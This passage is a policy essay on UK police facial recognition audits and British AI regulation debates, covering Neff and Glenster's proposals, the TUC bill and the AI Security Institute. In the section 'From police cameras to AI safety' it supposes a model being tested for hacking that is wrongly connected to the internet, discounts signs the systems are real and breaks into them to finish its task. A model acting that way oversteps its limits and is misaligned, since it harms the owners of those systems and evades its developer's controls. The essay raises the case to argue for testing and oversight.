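In their conference paper on the project, *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) drew lessons for other researchers about how audits shift power, how to fit them to a particular context, how they reveal what is not transparent, and how they lead to accountability. The Met case shows how an audit can expose secrecy, because the gaps in the record became findings. Radiya-Dixit had said at the launch that a version for India might need to look at religion and caste. An audit can also shift some power by giving outsiders better questions to put to the police, which Sampson liked about this one.

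The evidence on accountability is weaker. Deborah Raji and her colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that organisations can ignore an outside audit or use a good result to hide deeper problems. South Wales and Gwent police adopted a facial recognition app for phones in December 2024, two years after the trial version had failed. Sampson had said at the launch that an ethics body needs the power to halt a project, but neither the centre nor its scorecard could halt one.

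### What later tests and audits found

In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police used. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the software made few false matches and showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex, but differences between groups appeared at lower thresholds. The centre welcomed the tests in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), but pointed out that the Met had run its ten trials at 0.55, where the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people. Radiya-Dixit could not find this out from the Met's published documents. The centre added that accurate software could still worsen over-policing if officers mostly used it on people of colour.

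South Wales Police did better in its next outside examination. In August 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it had begun a series of audits of police forces with South Wales and Gwent (ICO, 2025). It found that both forces' use of facial recognition complied with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reported that trained staff were checking the results and that the regulator had agreed the audit's scope with both forces beforehand. The audit is good evidence that practice had improved since the Bridges case. It doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because it examined later practice and data protection is only part of one section of the scorecard.

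Essex Police had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts and promised to keep its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat ethnic groups equally. Because the force had published its assessment, the campaign group Big Brother Watch was able to notice that the 0.6 came from tests of NEC's software, although Essex used Corsight's. The mistake lay in how the force had read someone else's results, so a laboratory test could not have caught it.

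University of Cambridge researchers then studied the Essex system between January and June 2025, using paid actors. Biometric Update reported that at the force's usual setting the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist and very rarely flagged anyone by mistake. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. If that pattern holds in police use, a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person.

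Essex had commissioned two independent studies, and one found no statistically relevant bias. Essex still stopped using the system after its 77th deployment, on 26 August 2025, and asked the supplier about updating the software. The National Physical Laboratory's 89% came from a later test on a standard dataset, so the new conditions, any software update, or both could explain the improvement. Recognition rates in that test ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference the laboratory did not find statistically significant. In March 2026 Essex said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could start again.

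The Information Commissioner audited Essex Police in November 2025, while the force had paused its live facial recognition because of possible bias, and found "reasonable" assurance that the system complied with data protection law. The researchers Essex commissioned had access that Radiya-Dixit lacked, but the force decided what to commission and when to stop.

Police facial recognition cameras now scan millions of faces a year, according to Computer Weekly, and by March 2026 seven more forces, including Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire, were adopting live facial recognition. No statute deals specifically with the technology, so police have relied on common-law powers together with human rights, equality and data protection law. The College of Policing has issued national guidance on whom forces may look for and where. The government explained in a letter published by UK Parliament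 that the Bridges judgment had left these two points for clarification.

In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission called the Met's use of facial recognition unlawful and won permission to intervene in a case brought by Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner whom officers had wrongly stopped at London Bridge (Big Brother Watch, *The Met's use of facial recognition is unlawful, regulator says*, 2025). The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework that December, and Oswald, McCartney and colleagues responded in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026). Privacy International (2026) welcomed the consultation but noted that the Met had reportedly scanned about a million faces in the first five months of 2025. Ministers had come to share the centre's view that the law needed attention, but they did not back a ban.

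### From police cameras to AI safety

Neff makes a similar argument about the most advanced AI models. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, she attended an event on live facial recognition with the Met at the Alan Turing Institute and then spoke about AI risks at the Royal Society. In her *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) wrote that safety "isn't just a technical problem" and that employers and workers were already facing it. The next day she listed what Britain needed, including better skills, stronger regulators and meaningful legislation, and wrote that these were "not the kinds of policies that are on the table" at the summit.

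Neff still thought the summit useful. On 31 October she credited it with bringing research together and doing "important horizon scanning" of safety concerns between countries. She was also glad that two prominent social scientists, Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson, would be at Bletchley, which meant that sociotechnical approaches would be "well represented". She is much harsher in her 2025 essay, where she writes that companies at the summit presented themselves as the only true experts. Both accounts could be right if the social scientists attended but had little influence, though the diary offers no evidence either way.

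An audit of one deployment can miss dangerous behaviour in the model itself, which is a more serious problem for general-purpose AI than for face-matching software. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a supposedly sealed simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to the internet. The model might discount signs that the systems it finds are real, and break into them to finish its task. A hospital or bank using the same model for paperwork could have good training, a strong ethics committee and a clear complaints procedure without discovering this tendency. An audit of deployed systems would also come too late to prevent a break-in during testing.

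People would also be at fault in such a case. Someone would have misconfigured the test, and a good audit of the developer's procedures might find the open connection beforehand. Tests of the model also could not show how long the developer would take to warn the owners of the systems the model had entered. But even a developer with perfect procedures would have to test its model to learn how it would behave once it had a way out.

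Neff's position makes most sense as an addition to technical testing. The scorecard includes accuracy and bias, the centre welcomed the laboratory's tests and used their results against the Met, and Neff said that safety isn't "just" technical. But even a facial recognition system that made no mistakes could fail her standard if the police used it to watch a peaceful protest. By the same reasoning, an organisation with excellent oversight should not be able to use an advanced model that had failed a safety test. The audit has no rule for this because it was designed for software that only matches faces.

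The remaining problem is that such audits are hard to scale. Radiya-Dixit needed a year to develop her method and apply it to three deployments, and Neff noted at the launch how much work it had taken. A single general-purpose model may be used in thousands of workplaces and public services. Auditors could examine only the riskiest of these uses, and they would need a legal right to see documents like the bias evaluation that the Met did not release.

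## Binding rules and stronger regulators

In its June 2023 response to the white paper, the centre asked for clear legal powers to obtain information about AI systems, among many other things. Ann Kristin Glenster wrote the response, and its arguments are hers and the centre's rather than Neff's.

### The case against optional principles

Glenster (2023), in *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with ministers that existing regulators should apply the five principles in their own fields, but she objected that nothing obliged the regulators to do so. Each could pick the principles it thought relevant and would have to fit them around its existing statutory duties. She expected many to address the principles only after all their other work.

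She also found the principles too vague to apply. For instance, it wasn't clear whether "fairness" required a developer to prevent discriminatory results or to hire a more diverse team of programmers.

The government planned to later require regulators to have due regard to the principles. Glenster warned that people would see this as "little more than a tick-box exercise", and that harmful systems would already be in use by the time it became law. But a similar duty in British law is stronger than she implied. The Equality Act requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the Court of Appeal found in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached it. That duty applied to the police themselves, however, while the white paper's would have applied only to regulators, so someone harmed by a company's software could at most have complained that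 a regulator had not properly considered the principles.

Glenster proposed safety-by-design instead. Organisations that develop or use AI would have to show that they had identified and addressed the specific risks of their systems. They would publish their risk assessments, which members of the public or civil rights groups could challenge before the regulator. If the regulator found an assessment inadequate, it would have to give the organisation specific guidance, and it could fine organisations that did not comply. She also wanted academics and civil society to help monitor the scheme, with clear powers to obtain information that companies might otherwise withhold by claiming confidentiality or intellectual property.

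Her proposal has no threshold of risk or size, so a café with a booking chatbot would apparently have to give the public a risk assessment, as a bank would. She also did not supply the sharper definitions she asked for. At one point she called for fines when organisations fail to "have regard to the principles", which is close to the weak standard she had rejected for regulators.

### A hiring tool under both schemes

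If hiring software has learned to mark down anyone with a year's gap in their work history, an employer that rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off would turn away many women who took time off to look after children.

Under the white paper, the employer has no new duty. The Information Commissioner might issue guidance on explaining scores, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on fairness, but the employer could ignore both unless it was also breaking existing law. A rejected applicant keeps her rights under that law, but has to suspect the software before she can use them. A duty to have due regard would make both regulators consider the problem, but the equality commission could still conclude that it had no money to investigate. Holmes (2026) writes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that the commission's budget has been frozen for over a decade.

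Under Glenster's proposal, the employer would have to assess how the software could harm applicants and publish what it had done to address those harms. For example, it might remove career gaps from the score and compare the results for men and women. It would also have to explain to applicants how the software affects decisions about them. If the assessment did not mention career gaps, a women's rights group could complain to the regulator without first finding a rejected applicant willing to sue.

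The main advantage is that scrutiny could start before the software had turned anyone down. But it would only work if somebody read the assessments and the regulators had enough staff to rule on the complaints. Glenster asked for central government to have the resources to coordinate regulators and the power to make them draw up enforcement plans.

### The government's defence of flexibility

Ministers kept the principles voluntary in their February 2024 reply. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Commons science committee, gave a good reason for waiting. He said the EU was moving to "legislate before they know exactly what legislation is required", according to PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*. He would support faster legislation if companies ignored the regulators or a gap appeared in the regulators' powers.

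Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, replied that an AI law would take a year or more to pass. He did not want Britain to wait for "a Post Office-style scandal". In the Post Office case, hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because of faulty accounting software, and the convictions took years to overturn. Clark's approach offers little to people harmed before anyone finds the gap.

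Labour now makes a similar case for flexibility. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, because regulators understand the risks and the competition in their own sectors. She also said that data protection and online safety law already apply to AI, and that her department had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe innovation (Hansard, 2026).

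The government's main new bill on the subject would loosen rules. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced no further AI regulation but included a Regulating for Growth Bill, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The bill would let businesses test products in "sandboxes", trials in which regulators temporarily relax existing rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned the Lords that a successful trial could lead ministers to set a law aside permanently.

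Some Conservatives who oppose a single AI regulator still want legislation. In the same debate, Lord Harper, who had served in the government that wrote the white paper, called for a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. His proposal is close to Glenster's position, although Harper also wanted regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

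Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, objected that red tape favours established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". Neff should take this seriously, because she complains that a few large companies already have too much power. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting very small firms or low-risk uses, but Glenster's submission proposes neither.

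Clark's position became harder to defend in September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found gaps that leave people without redress (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). If the committee is right, one of Clark's own conditions for legislating has been met. The committee also found that powerful developers pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which may be worse placed to spot the risks. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers too.

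Prime Minister Burnham wants agreement on international principles first. Glenster objected to this sequence in 2023 because people in Britain are unlikely to be able to enforce an international framework in their own courts, or to afford to do so if they can. A job applicant would gain little from the Manchester Compact unless Parliament turned it into law.

### Thirteen regulators and £10 million

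New powers would achieve little if regulators could not use them. Neff co-signed the foreword to ai@cam's December 2024 brief, which reviewed 13 regulators' responses to the government's request for their plans on AI. The nuclear regulator had published a report in 2021 on the difficulties of applying its safety rules to AI, while the energy regulator was still consulting on its approach. Many had issued general guidance, but few gave examples of enforcement. The equality commission said it had difficulty paying for more staff.

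The brief contrasted the £10 million that ministers had given regulators to develop their AI skills with the £100 million for the AI Safety Institute to test a small number of models. Split equally among the 13 regulators, the £10 million would be about £770,000 each. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the regulators already had budgets and staff, while the institute started with neither. But the regulators also received only a small part of the £100 million that the government announced for AI regulation in February 2024, nearly £90 million of which went to research hubs and a partnership with the US, according to PoliticsHome.

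ai@cam recommended starting with a detailed analysis of where regulators' powers overlap and where nobody has any. This is more cautious than Glenster's call for immediate legislation, and it would have tested Clark's argument directly. An analysis of hiring, for example, could have established which regulator should act when an employer's software marks down career gaps, and whether it had the power to inspect the software before anyone complained.

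### The trade unions' AI bill

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) published its model bill in April 2024. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted it, and they avoided the café problem by limiting most of the duties to important decisions about people at work. Allen and Masters, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, call a decision "high-risk" if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. Before using AI to make or support such a decision, an employer would have to:

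- assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, and repeat the assessment at least once a year;
- consult its staff, and start consulting any recognised union at least a month beforehand;
- keep a register of the AI systems it uses for these decisions.

Anyone harmed by a decision could ask for a personal explanation and for a human to reconsider it. Employers could not use software that claims to read emotions from people's faces or voices if it might disadvantage them. In a discrimination case, the employer would have to prove that its system had not discriminated. It would have a defence if it had neither built nor modified the system, had audited it thoroughly beforehand and had put safeguards in place.

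The woman with a career gap would be better off under this bill than under Glenster's proposal in one respect, because she could take her own case to an employment tribunal without having to prove how the software worked. But the audit defence could leave her without compensation if the employer had carefully checked a tool that still discriminated against her. Employers would also only have to consult their existing workers, so applicants, whom the software scores, would have no say in whether the employer used it.

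When Neff became co-chair of the bill's advisory committee in 2023, she said that "laws must be fit for purpose and ensure that AI works for all", the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy reported. At the bill's launch, she said workers already faced "increased surveillance, biased hiring systems and shoddy management algorithms", and welcomed the ban on "pseudo-science" emotion recognition, according to Fortune's *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI* (2024).

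The government did not take up the bill. Ministers had just confirmed that they had no plans for AI legislation, though Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* suggested the bill could prove influential. In 2025, peers tried instead to amend Labour's Employment Rights Bill when it reached the Lords. One moved amendments on AI at work and cited research by the Institute for the Future of Work, on whose board Neff sits. Lord Holmes proposed putting many of the white paper's principles into employment law and requiring organisations to appoint an AI officer, according to Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025).

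The bill became the Employment Rights Act that December. Six months later, Lord Holmes was still complaining that software rejected young applicants without their knowledge and that they had little redress. The human rights committee has since recommended a ban on AI that infers emotions, an idea the TUC had proposed earlier.

### Generative AI and the most powerful models

The centre's other case for legislation was mainly economic. In *Generative AI*, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) thought Britain could not realistically lead the world in foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. It had too little computing power and investment, with $31 billion of venture capital in 2022 against $235 billion in the US. They argued that Britain would gain more from helping ordinary businesses apply the models. Because firms and the public might reject technology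 they did not trust, Glenster and Gilbert proposed an AI bill, further laws for particular sectors and a central office to ensure that regulators enforced the rules.

Glenster and Gilbert judged the government's approach more favourably than Glenster had in June. They called it more "concrete and pragmatic" in many ways than the EU's, and warned that overly restrictive rules could hold generative AI back. But they also wanted Parliament to ban high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure. They said the EU planned to allow high-risk uses under strict conditions, so their bill would have been stricter than the EU's rules on this point.

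In the foreword, Neff, Diane Coyle and Neil Lawrence hoped the brief would show how to use "regulatory and legislative power today" so that the public could trust the technology. They clearly endorsed legislation there but did not discuss what the bill should forbid.

The brief does not cover the risk that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence, partly because a government taskforce was already working on AI safety. Leaving that work to the taskforce was sensible for a paper on productivity, but it meant that the proposed bill mostly concerned how people use AI and would have done little about a model that became dangerous during development.

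Ritchie, Anderljung and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation. They propose a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development, alongside the existing regulators of AI use. It could examine a developer's safeguards before the developer trained or tested a model with strong hacking skills, but it would not help an applicant rejected by ordinary hiring software. Parliament could create this regulator and also pass the TUC's bill, although the two would compete for parliamentary time and for the small number of people who understand the technology.

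The AI Security Institute already does part of this work. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that it had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. But Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out that the institute is only a unit within a government department, so a future government could close it overnight. He wants Parliament to make it an independent body by law. The centre's argument about voluntary principles applies to frontier AI too, because the institute could do good work and still be closed.

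Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the institute's new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Neff does not seem to have commented publicly on the change. Kyle did not list biased hiring software, which leaves that problem to regulators with far less money. Any new law may have a similar focus. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence in September 2026 but was considering narrower measures on national security.

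### Neff on copyright and the Action Plan

Neff has been more outspoken about copyright. According to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government had consulted on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, letting developers mine copyrighted work freely, and letting them mine it unless the owner opted out. Neff co-wrote a brief on the subject, *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025). She said an opt-out would tell artists that "tech industry profitability is more valuable than their creations", according to the University of Cambridge.

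Rejecting the opt-out would protect British artists less than this suggests, because developers can train their models abroad whichever option ministers choose. In its lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped the claim over the training of the company's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK, as Breese reported. By early 2026, ministers were calling the issue a "genuine reset moment" and suggesting that it had been a mistake to begin the consultation with a preferred option, according to Holmes.

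In February 2026 Neff spoke at the launch of Lord Holmes's call for an AI bill covering the whole economy. She described the AI Opportunities Action Plan as "the tech sector's 50-point laundry list, not a strategic policy framework". That is a fair criticism of the plan's priorities, though it also recommended more money for regulators' AI skills. Her speaking at the launch shows that she wants a more coherent policy, but not necessarily that she supported every part of Holmes's bill, which would create a new AI authority.

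### Does regulation increase trust and adoption?

Glenster, Gilbert and Holmes all argue that binding rules would make people trust AI more, and that trust would lead them to use it more. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from polls. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, although Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* quoted the institute's director as putting support at 81%. Either figure is evidence that people want a regulator, but not that they would trust AI once they had one. In a poll by the TUC and YouGov, 77% opposed using AI to make hiring decisions, and many of them might still object even if an employer published an excellent risk assessment.

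Evidence that rules would encourage businesses to adopt AI is weaker still. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents about 20,000 business leaders, said, "Businesses don't fear regulation. They fear uncertainty." She added that small firms suffer most because they cannot afford legal advice. Coyle similarly said that unclear copyright law made AI companies hesitate to invest in Britain (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2025). Both are giving informed opinions, without data on what happens after a law passes.

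PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations* gives one of the few numbers. More than a third of 60 finance chiefs at very large American companies said a lack of standards discouraged investment in generative AI. The sample is small, and an industry body could write standards without a new law. The TUC (2026) cites a Microsoft report which found that involving workers in the design of AI raises productivity. This supports consulting workers, but employers can do that voluntarily, and the TUC and Microsoft both have an interest in the result.

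People have also adopted AI quickly without the legislation that is supposed to make them trust it. Birtwistle himself said that people had adopted ChatGPT faster than any other digital product in history, and Glenster and Gilbert reported that some employees were using it secretly at work. Trust may matter more to a hospital or bank, which has to answer for its mistakes, than to someone drafting an email.

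The opposite claim, that regulation drives companies away, is no better supported. Lord Black, a Conservative peer who chairs the News Media Association, noted that Google had offered publishers more control over their work after the competition regulator imposed binding rules on its search engine. Google did not leave Britain, but one very large company's response is weak evidence of how a start-up would respond. A proper test would have to compare similar firms before and after a rule came into force.

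Neff's case for regulating hiring software doesn't depend on whether the law increases AI adoption. A job applicant can't opt out of an employer's software the way she could stop using ChatGPT if she distrusted it. If the software rejects her, she needs an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.
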